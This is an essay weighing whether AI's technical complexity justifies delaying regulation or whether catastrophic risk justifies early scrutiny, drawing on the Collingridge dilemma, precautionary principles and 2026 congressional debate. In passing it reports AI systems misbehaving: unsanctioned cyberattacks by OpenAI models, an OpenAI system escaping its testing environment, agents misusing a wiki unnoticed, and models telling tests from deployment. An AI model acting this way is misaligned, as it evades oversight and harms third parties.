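# Technical Complexity as a Reason to Delay Regulation, and Catastrophic Risk as a Reason to Examine Early

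## What the dispute is about

Governments eventually regulate most dangerous technologies, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, but they seldom agree on when to start. The timing is hardest to settle when few people understand a technology and some of those who do warn that it could cause enormous harm, as with genetic engineering in the past and artificial intelligence (AI) today. Some lawmakers, companies and scholars argue that such a technology is too technical to regulate yet. Others argue that a credible warning of catastrophe calls for early and thorough examination, however difficult the subject.

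Two American lawmakers took opposing sides in this dispute in the autumn of 2026. *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, describes how email, flights and banking services failed within days of one another that November. Asked about the outages on Fox Business, Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, said that Congress was "not capable" of regulating something this complex and that the matter was up to AI's creators. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had rejected that reasoning in September, writing that members of Congress don't need a computer science degree to see the sense in requiring companies to be able to turn off a system that goes rogue. *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*, in Common Dreams, reports that Lieu was answering House Speaker Mike Johnson.

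Exchanges like this one mix two questions. The first is whether technical complexity, meaning the difficulty of understanding how a technology works or predicting what it will do, justifies delay. The second is when fear of a catastrophe justifies examining a technology early. Answering one does not settle the other. A legislator may believe that Congress could learn how AI works but see no hurry because the warnings seem overblown. Another may take the warnings seriously but doubt that anyone can yet write a good rule, and so want hearings and tests now and binding limits later.

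Complexity also covers two kinds of ignorance, that of legislators and that of the experts themselves, and Mike Johnson appealed to both in the television interview that provoked Lieu. Congress, he said, "is obviously less qualified" than the developers. He added, according to Davis (2026) in *'Do your job or get out'*, that the people raising the alarm have "very different ideas about what the guardrails should be". A legislature that knows less than the experts can hire some of them or call them as witnesses, but this does not help with questions the experts cannot answer. Experts do not fully understand AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the inner workings of current models remain poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

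### From a hearing to a ban

"Regulate" covers measures that have little in common. The lightest is an inquiry, in which a committee holds hearings or an agency demands documents, and nobody has to change what they build. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, and other experts wanted a vigorous investigation of the November outages, even though companies and officials had blamed many of them on misconfigured systems and faulty updates.

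Disclosure rules require more of companies, which must report certain facts about their products, regularly or after an accident. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report how they develop their models and what incidents occur, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) from the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for such laws. The Act covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which laws often identify by the computing power used to train them. It is one of dozens of AI bills that Bullis (2026) surveyed in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

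In testing and audit, an outsider examines the product or the firm, so the government no longer relies on the company's own account. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two major American AI developers, supported independent watchdogs of this kind in September 2026, as WQCS reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

Inquiries, disclosure and audits count as early scrutiny when they are official or compulsory and come before serious harm. Restrictions are heavier measures that limit what anyone may build, release or use. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission first. A pause stops the work for a time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews one example, in which the United States halted funding for experiments that made lethal influenza viruses more transmissible while experts assessed the danger. A ban has no end date. In *When to Regulate AI*, Chesterman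 allows that a true threat to human existence could justify a ban on research into general AI, comparable to the restrictions on biological and chemical weapons. No major jurisdiction had supported such a ban when he wrote.

Scrutiny and restriction overlap. A test is also a restriction if a product cannot be released without passing it. Lieu's off switch is a design requirement, which is more restrictive than an audit but less so than a licence.

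"Do not regulate yet" may therefore reject every measure in this range or only the heaviest ones. Read literally, Ron Johnson's remark that the matter is up to AI's creators rules out any rule, though not a hearing, and it sets no condition for regulating later. Mike Johnson's objection was narrower. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that he ruled out a moratorium, saying that China would overtake the United States, but wanted the companies to sit down with Congress and work out the right balance. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, made a still narrower objection in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, published after a Senate hearing in 2023. It opposed licensing, which it expected to burden new competitors with costs. President Trump's position is harder to place. He told CBS one Sunday that "we can put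 guardrails" on AI and wrote the next day that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president.

Calls for immediate action also differ. In the same September week, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for immediate congressional action to slow things down, while Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders each called for restricting the technology. Someone who wants only an audit disagrees with all three about the remedy and may agree with Mike Johnson about moratoria.

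### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he started from. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early years a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify changing it. Later the consequences are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

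Collingridge called the early difficulty the prediction horn of the dilemma and the late one the control horn. His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Chesterman adds that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of the car in 1906 and identified the dust that cars threw up as the chief danger. Today transport produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to cut them meet economic and political resistance. The commission looked early enough, but it was studying a few cars on country roads, and the harm came from hundreds of millions of them.

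Controlling a technology late is hard for two reasons. Croy stresses that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on politics, arguing that by the time the harm is clear, firms and users have an interest in keeping the technology as it is and resist changes.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless. He thought little of attempts to predict better and concentrated on keeping technology controllable. He argued that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little harm while it lasts, and they can undo it at little expense. He called this property corrigibility, and in practice it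 means keeping several technical options open, for instance by building many small power stations instead of a few enormous ones.

Croy found a gap in this advice. Corrigibility costs money because someone has to monitor the technology, bear the errors and pay for repairs, and nobody can estimate those costs early on, for the same reason that nobody can foresee the harms. A planner in 1908 who could not imagine smog could not have budgeted for measuring it. Even choosing the correctable option therefore requires some ability to predict. Croy thought people usually have some of that ability. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because much about the electric car was already familiar.

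The record of regulation since Collingridge wrote supports Croy on this point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety rules, argues that new technologies often do harm by old mechanisms. A novel factory may emit a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades, and regulators can then act without understanding the factory. Control of nuclear power was strong even though knowledge of how a reactor might fail was poor, because a small number of competent operators ran the plants and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Collingridge had thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly. The article calls the result a success, though it concedes that a few decades without many disasters may be too short a period to judge the risk of rare and terrible ones.

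The same article lists the cases in which the dilemma still applies: harms that occur through a newly discovered mechanism, harms that depend mainly on how people respond to the technology, and technologies so loosely defined that one name covers activities with quite different risks. It places AI in the last group, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. This classification is based on broad resemblance rather than close study of AI, so it gives a reason to expect difficulty but cannot show how much.

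### Slow law and slow evidence

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as compounding the Collingridge dilemma. Writers often mention the two together, but they are distinct, since a legislature that knew everything about a technology's effects could still pass its law too late. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) blames gridlocked legislatures, rigid agencies and slow courts. It says that, as a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, while others have no meaningful oversight.

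In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book on the pacing problem edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland observes that privacy rules often describe a technology at one moment when it is already changing. Broader wording does not always help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in terms that favoured no particular technology, but home video recorders and then digital streaming still produced disputes that the drafters had not foreseen. Both camps can use the pacing problem, since a legislature may prefer not to write rules because they age badly, or may prefer to begin early because it works slowly.

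*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI almost unchanged. Early action is easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer but harder to address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with the help of more than 100 experts and containing no policy recommendations, uses its own term, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

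Bengio and colleagues extend Collingridge's worry about technologies becoming too entrenched to change. They see the same danger in rules, since a hasty law may outlast the misunderstanding that produced it.

They also explain why evidence is slow to arrive. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Waiting would do little to reduce that secrecy, though an early law would do little to advance the science of testing, which is still immature.

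Evidence also goes out of date. The report drew on research published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By September 2026, TheWrap was describing unsanctioned cyberattacks by OpenAI's models in the preceding months. These attacks don't meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining it, but they are a kind of evidence the report did not have.

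### Before the harm or after it

Every measure from disclosure requirements to a ban applies before harm occurs, and so requires some guess about what may go wrong. Liability applies afterwards, when someone injured by a product sues and a court decides whether the maker must pay. The prospect of paying gives the maker a reason to take care in advance, but legislators don't have to predict the harm, and the judge has an actual injury to examine. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that courts applying broad statutes or judge-made law usually respond to new facts sooner than legislatures do.

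A paper on Section 230, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, shows what supporters of this route fear from early legislation. Section 230 is the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The paper supports protecting websites when they moderate content in good faith, but objects to the broader immunity because Congress stopped courts from developing rules over time in response to actual harm. Someone who opposes early rules for AI may similarly want the law to bind AI companies, but through the courts.

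Liability assumes that the harm leaves someone to sue, a defendant able to pay and a society able to do better next time. In this dispute, a catastrophic outcome means harm so large or so hard to reverse that society cannot let it happen once and correct course afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, but so would lesser disasters. Regulation that catches up late also depends on society being able to correct course. Governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this pattern as a success only where nature can absorb the damage without sudden or irreversible collapse. The dispute is partly about whether AI could cause catastrophic harm.

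The precautionary principle addresses such cases. Its simplest version holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction against serious harm. This version does not specify how probable the harm must be or how much a government should do about it, so a legislature could follow it by demanding a company's test results or by banning the product. Some versions require much more, for instance that a developer prove a product safe before selling it.

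## The case for waiting: the technology is too hard to regulate yet

"Too complex to regulate" can mean at least five things. Lawmakers may not understand the technology (the competence argument). Perhaps nobody yet knows what it will do (uncertainty). It may change so quickly that any rule is out of date by the time it takes effect (pace). There may be no agreed test that a law could require products to pass (measurement). Or its uses may differ too much for one rule to suit them all (variety).

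Politicians often conflate lawmakers' ignorance of AI with the speed at which it changes. Marco Rubio, then a senator from Florida, argued in The Washington Times (2023) that few lawmakers had given AI much thought before ChatGPT appeared, and that computer scientists themselves could barely keep up with it. Training senators would help only with the first problem. Rubio also feared that large companies would shape the rules in their own favour and that America would lose its lead to China, but neither fear depends on the technology being complex. He still favoured a ban on transferring AI technology to foreign adversaries, and perhaps a duty to disclose that content was AI-generated.

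### Lawmakers who do not understand it

Politicians tend to make the competence argument about themselves. "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told a technology conference in June 2023, according to Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing‘ in AI regulation* (2023). He was more careful that year in Fox News' *Kamala Harris roasted for her definition of artificial intelligence*, saying that AI would certainly need a regulatory framework over the coming decades, but that Congress lacked "even the barest modicum of understanding" and was more likely to do harm than good.

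Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, drew a different conclusion from Congress's lack of understanding. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might damage it with regulation anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. Kennedy accepted the competence argument and also feared a catastrophe, and he responded by asking the specialists for two or three reforms, in plain English. (The wording comes from an unofficial machine transcript in HYGO News' *3 Hypotheses From Kennedy*.)

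Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, extended the charge from Congress to the whole government. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he told NBC in May 2023, as Futurism reported. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves to avoid a race to the bottom.

If these critics are right, the remedy depends on whether lawmakers can learn. If they can, there is a case for a short delay. Representative Ted Lieu, who by 2026 was rejecting the competence argument, said at an industry event in June 2023 that members were "still in learning mode". That was more than three years ago. Adam Scott Wandt, who teaches public policy at John Jay College, thinks the ignorance is permanent. He wrote in The Washington Times (2024) that legislators have too many subjects to specialise in any, and that modern technology takes a kind of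 knowledge that Congress "doesn't and can't have". If he is right, waiting achieves nothing, because Congress will be no better equipped in 2030. It would have to delegate the subject, as legislatures do with medicines and aircraft, and decide who should receive the power.

Schmidt would have left regulation to the companies, but he did not hold that view for long. MIT Sloan reports that on another occasion he asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on anything. By October 2023 he was saying that governments would need to lead with regulation (Harvard Gazette, 2023), and in December 2024 he told an interviewer that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions" (Fortune, 2024). The companies have changed their position too, and by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all seeking greater government oversight, according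 to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

The competence argument may also exaggerate how much legislators need to know. Jang's *We can't regulate AI* gives the example of American railways. In 1887 Congress required rail fares to be "reasonable and just", and its members didn't need to understand steam engines to do so. The example has limits, since a rule about boilers would have required engineers. Even for fares, Congress set only the general standard and created a commission to apply it.

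Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, told the New York Times in 2023 that lawmakers had to understand AI and agree on its dangers before regulating it. On July 23, 2026, he introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, saying that the law had to keep pace with AI without undermining innovation, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that he had been pushing for a federal framework for years without success, so the bill was not a reversal of his position.

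His bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), leaves the technical judgements to specialists. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, and panels of experts would advise it on granting and revoking the licences. In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

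### Effects that nobody can foresee

The uncertainty argument applies to experts as much as to senators. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, starts from the psychological finding that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. AEI argues that regulators do the same when they govern a new technology as if it were a familiar one. Its example is European broadband, where rules designed for telephone monopolies discouraged investment in rival networks. Lawmakers now risk treating systems such as ChatGPT like older data-analysis software, although even the people who build applications on them cannot explain how the systems reach their results.

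If that is true, it weakens Schmidt's version of the competence argument, because leaving decisions to the industry would still leave them to people who do not know the answer.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to choose the right remedy. A California rule on the flammability of furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants whose health harms emerged only later. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an essay on the website Lawfare, the law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) use this case to show how one large state's mistake spreads. They conclude that rules enacted before anyone understands a problem "have little hope of solving it", and that doing nothing may be the best option.

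The best-known theory behind this caution comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people. Much of it is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week or which customer would accept a substitute. People act on such knowledge but could not write it all down and send it to a planning board. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users cut back without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. To get the same result by command, a planner would need to know how much tin each user could do without.

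For AI, the dispersed knowledge is mostly about uses. Radiologists and hotel managers learn where a model helps and where it fails by trying it, and no committee could list those cases in advance. Wandt calls Congress's difficulty a "knowledge problem", the usual name for Hayek's point, though he does not mention Hayek. He would leave the future of AI to markets and individual choice.

Hayek did not take the argument this far. He was arguing against central planning, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted restrictions on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. He also accepted that prices fail when harm falls on people outside the transaction, as factory smoke does. A catastrophe caused by AI would mainly harm such people. Knowledge of what the most capable models can do is also concentrated in a handful of companies, which hold it in test results and incident records,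 and a government could demand copies. Hayek's argument is much stronger when applied to how customers will use a model, which the companies do not know either.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned the preference for trial and error into a general policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems if they arise. Under this policy, anyone who wants to restrict an invention must first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer's main reason is that a society that plans around worst-case scenarios gives up the greatest benefits of new technology, and nobody can count benefits that never came about. Because he makes an exception for serious harm, someone who finds the warnings about AI compelling could accept his principle and still favour restricting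 AI.

Kevin Frazier, one of the two Lawfare essayists, recommends pursuing such learning for AI through pilot programmes, legal safe harbours and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules (*Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, 2025). Cruz has proposed a sandbox law for AI under which, according to Lawfare, the White House science office would tell Congress each year which regulations to repeal or amend in light of the trials. Those reports would help Congress loosen or adjust existing rules, but they are not designed to show where new ones are needed.

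Frazier once thought Congress should do nothing, but by December 2025 he wanted it to act, largely to stop states from enforcing laws based on remote existential risks. He also said that society, when learning by experiment, should tolerate only errors that are "small and diverse".

Uncertainty about a technology's effects is the best of the five reasons for delay, because time can resolve it. But it justifies waiting only if useful information arrives in the meantime and errors stay as small as Frazier requires. It is also a weak objection to measures that produce information, such as compulsory incident reports.

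Dickinson and Frazier reply that audits and disclosures create only the appearance of oversight if the government has not paid for people able to evaluate them. They compare audits and disclosures to the environmental impact statements that American law requires, which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million each and whose benefits auditors have struggled to establish. Cost is a minor objection for the largest AI companies, since the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessments only of developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and $2 million is 0.02% of that. The lack of qualified evaluators is a more serious objection, but it is a reason for the government to hire some.

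### The man with the red flag

Advocates of waiting often cite Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 as a cautionary example, and AEI does too. The Act required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards in front of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, warn riders, signal the driver to stop when necessary and help horses get past. It also limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. AEI says that Parliament repealed the law in 1896, and that Vermont passed a similar one in 1894 and dropped it two years later.

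The red flag rule of 1865 was written for the heavy steam engines then on British roads. The story is usually told as an example of regulating the motor car too early, but Karl Benz did not patent his car until 1886. Parliament had already removed the flag in an 1878 amendment, while still requiring someone to walk twenty yards ahead of the vehicle. That requirement applied to cars until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896.

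AEI says the law did harm in three ways: it deprived people of faster travel; it guarded against drivers losing control of their vehicles, which was less likely with an engine than with a horse; and it got people used to slow engines, so that many more were hurt after the repeal when they failed to get out of the way. The first harm is certain, since nobody could drive faster than a person could walk. The second claim misreads the Act. The duties of the man on foot concerned riders and frightened horses, which were a real hazard on roads full of them. AEI gives no figure or source for the injuries after repeal. The Acts may be part of the reason Britain started making cars later than Germany and France, but AEI does not compare the countries or weigh the accidents prevented against the travel lost.

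The red flag laws show that an old rule can hamper a new invention for years, but not that Parliament should have left steam engines alone in 1865. The rule's harm also remains unproven. Vermont made a similar mistake and corrected it in two years. Both cases support reviewing rules often rather than postponing them.

### Rules that are out of date on arrival

Dickinson and Frazier make the pace argument when they write that passing durable laws about a particular form of AI is like "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Businesses reorganise around a statute, and some come to depend on it, so a bad one survives. Lieu similarly said in 2023 that correcting a mistaken Act of Congress takes another Act.

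Their main example is the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. Legislators in California and New York chose a threshold high enough to catch only the largest models, but developers use more computing power every year, so a rule meant for a few extreme cases comes to cover ordinary ones. The two scholars also doubt that computing power is a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

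The FRONTIER Act uses such a threshold, 10^26 training operations. A Commerce Department official would review the figure at least every two years and could raise it without a new Act but could not lower it. Raising it addresses the problem Dickinson and Frazier describe, in which a law comes to cover too many models. But if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover it.

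Delay does not solve the problem of pace. If AI keeps changing at its present speed, a law passed in 2030 will become outdated as quickly as one passed now. Waiting helps only if the technology is about to stabilize, and people who make the pace argument seldom predict that. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case from uncertainty. A legislature that waits to learn about today's models will finish studying them after companies have replaced them, and could repeat the process indefinitely.

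The pace argument does support laws that are easy to change. Dickinson and Frazier suggest sunset clauses, regular reviews, and "sunrise" clauses, which would delay a law until an agency had the staff or the tests to enforce it. They expect legislators to neglect all of these, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision, so they would rely mainly on judge-made law. Courts could apply existing defamation rules to a chatbot's false statements. When an injured person cannot prove what went wrong inside a machine, existing doctrines let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself.

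A court cannot hear such a claim until someone has suffered an injury. Dickinson and Frazier, two of the firmest advocates of waiting, accept that novel risks to whole systems may also need statutes, provided those statutes are narrow and temporary.

### No agreed test to write into law

A more specific argument for waiting is that there is no agreed way to measure the danger of an AI model. A law can forbid drivers to exceed 30 miles an hour because everyone agrees how to measure speed. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, Schmidt applied the point to AI's proper role in society, saying that people who cannot define what they want from AI will struggle to regulate it. He then suggested that a group of 10 to 20 people draw up a list of possible rules, so he treated the lack of definitions as work to be done.

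Supporters of the FRONTIER Act accept that AI is hard to regulate. In a statement from Fathom (2026), Andrew Freedman, the head of a nonprofit that developed and promotes independent verification, says AI is "hard to measure and it moves faster than any law can keep up with". He would keep test methods out of the statute. Each organisation that wants a licence to assess AI companies would propose its own benchmarks and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the technology made its methods obsolete.

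This relieves Congress of choosing a test without supplying one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An assessor would have to estimate both, and Bengio and colleagues found the science of testing still immature. The Commerce Department would also have to decide whether each assessor's plan was adequate, which requires the kind of expertise that Schmidt said nobody in government had.

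The measurement argument therefore supports delaying only rules that make permission depend on passing a test. A regulator without a valid test might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and no one could tell. Other duties don't need such a test. For example, the bill would require large developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), which a company can do without a benchmark of danger.

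### Too many uses for one rule

AEI writes of the "near-infinite variety" of what the new systems can do. The same model may draft a sermon, screen job applicants or help a hospital read scans, and a safeguard that suits the hospital would make no sense for the sermon. This variety is a reason against delay, because legislators can write different rules for different uses and start with the ones they already understand.

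In TRAILS's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult — or Even Impossible*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes broad AI rules, recommends regulating what a model does rather than the model itself. The article cites the Federal Communications Commission, which barred AI-generated voices from robocalls by explaining how its existing rules applied to them. The agency did not have to understand how software imitates a voice. Wandt similarly argues that health care, finance and transport already have regulators whose rules cover new tools.

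Cruz now follows this route too. He still wants a "light touch", modelled on American internet policy in the 1990s, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Yet he also co-wrote a bill that would make AI companies set up family accounts so parents could supervise their children's use of chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* reports that the committee approved it unanimously in 2026. In 2023 Cruz said that Congress knew too little about AI to regulate it, but to write this bill its members needed to know less about how a chatbot works than about children and obscene content.

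Rules about how a product is used don't cover harms that occur before anyone uses it. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of the company's testing environment and did things that a Los Angeles Times columnist said would have amounted to a string of white-collar felonies if a person had done them. A rule about hiring software or children's chatbots would not have applied, because the system was being tested. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape that week as a reason for sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which covers the developer as well as the product.

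## The case for early scrutiny: catastrophe leaves no second attempt

Supporters of early scrutiny usually agree that AI is hard to understand, but argue that this is no reason to wait.

1. Governments usually learn how to regulate a technology from the harm it does.
2. They cannot learn from a catastrophic outcome in this way, because society would not get to try again.
3. Examining a technology costs very little compared with what a catastrophe would destroy.
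4. Examination should therefore begin before anyone fully understands the technology.

Governments have learned from disasters that left society able to legislate. After the Titanic sank in 1912, governments drew up the first international convention on safety at sea. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and within a year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

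Smaller accidents might come before a catastrophe and give governments something to learn from in time. Representative Jay Obernolte said in September 2026 that there had been "warning shots lately" and that he wanted Congress to act before a "Chernobyl moment", as Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*. But governments can learn from these accidents only if someone notices and investigates them. OpenAI's agents misused a German wiki for two months without any monitoring system catching them, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Two outside researchers discovered the misuse by searching the internet.

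The claim about cost assumes that an examination can find the danger. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for the newest systems. A bank can test a model that predicts loan defaults on old loans whose outcomes it knows. Nobody trains a general-purpose model for one such task, so evaluators test broad abilities like reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may be weak evidence of how the model performs in real work. However, examiners can also read incident logs and question engineers under oath, and neither depends on a good benchmark.

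### Precaution for the worst risks

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turned this reasoning into a legal principle. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle holds that regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He defends it partly on the grounds that people often misjudge expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected value as a thousand certain deaths, but people find the first much easier to ignore.

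Sunstein also expects politicians to delay without good reason, because the public pays for precautions immediately but may not benefit for decades. Dickinson and Frazier, who argue for waiting, fear instead that voters reward visible action. Both could be right, since legislators may neglect a danger for years and then overreact to a scandal.

His remaining ground is the distinction between risk, where people can estimate probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Under uncertainty nobody can calculate an expected value, and Sunstein sees this as a reason to give the worst case more attention. (He has a separate principle for irreversible harm, which treats a precaution as the price of being able to act later.)

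Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought that ordinary cost-benefit analysis was mostly sufficient for assessing catastrophic risks. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) deals mainly with asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He argued that all of them deserved serious examination and were not getting it, and that analysts could compare costs and benefits even where the probabilities were little better than guesses. Asteroids show why a small probability is not enough to dismiss a risk. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, puts their expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, even though they kill nobody in a typical year, because almost all the expected deaths come from the largest and rarest impacts.

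Posner valued the loss of the human race at $600 trillion, a figure that Mises Daily called an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of his whole method. At that value, an audit costing $2 million a year, the upper price that Dickinson and Frazier give for an environmental impact statement, would pay for itself if it lowered the annual probability of extinction by one in 300 million. But nobody could measure so small a reduction. The same arithmetic would also justify far more expensive measures if one assumed a large enough probability of catastrophe, so the case for any measure depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is.

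Posner thought only some precautions were worth their cost. Writing after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Posner (2006) argued in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that sirens and better emergency services would have saved many lives for less than the average loss from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would have saved more lives, but in most places it would probably have cost more than it was worth, because people would bear the cost every year and tsunamis are rare.

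Parson was persuaded that each of the four risks deserves more thought, but he found Posner's general method thin and unevenly applied. Posner worried about abrupt climate change, for example, without trying to estimate its probability. Parson thought the book's good arguments were specific to each risk. The case for examining AI therefore has to rest on evidence about AI rather than on a general formula for catastrophes.

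Posner set superintelligent machines aside in 2004 because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance. He still wanted preparations for future dangers to begin early, and in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* he wrote that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists". His proposals included a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research and a federal board with power to forbid research. A critic quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) replied that only political negotiation can settle differences in how people see risk. This is a stronger objection to the board than to the court, because experts can report on a danger without deciding how much of it the public should accept.

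### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked when it is reasonable to let the worst case decide a question. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) he defended the rule called maximin, which compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, the rule would be absurd, since nobody who obeyed it would cross a road to buy lunch. Gardiner therefore limited it to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971):

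- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They have little to lose by taking the cautious option.
- The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.

He added that only realistic outcomes count, because otherwise anyone could defeat any proposal by imagining a disaster that might follow from it.

The first example is a law that makes developers submit their most capable models to outside testers. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the catastrophes such a law would guard against, because there is no record of past cases to calculate from. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI and a Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican who used to be a research scientist, sees only "a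 false sense of urgency".

Society would also lose little by testing, which costs the developer some money and perhaps takes some weeks. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical*, so at least one leading company can tolerate a delay of that length. Without outside tests, a company could release a model capable of causing a catastrophe before anyone else knew about it. Few people would accept that, so all three conditions hold.

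Strictly applied, however, maximin gives no reason to test. Testers can miss a dangerous model, so the worst outcome is equally bad with or without testing. Testing only makes that outcome less likely, and likelihood plays no part in maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers versions of worst-case reasoning that avoid this problem by giving the worst outcome extra weight but not all the weight. Under those versions, a cheap measure that makes extinction less likely is worth taking even if it cannot rule extinction out.

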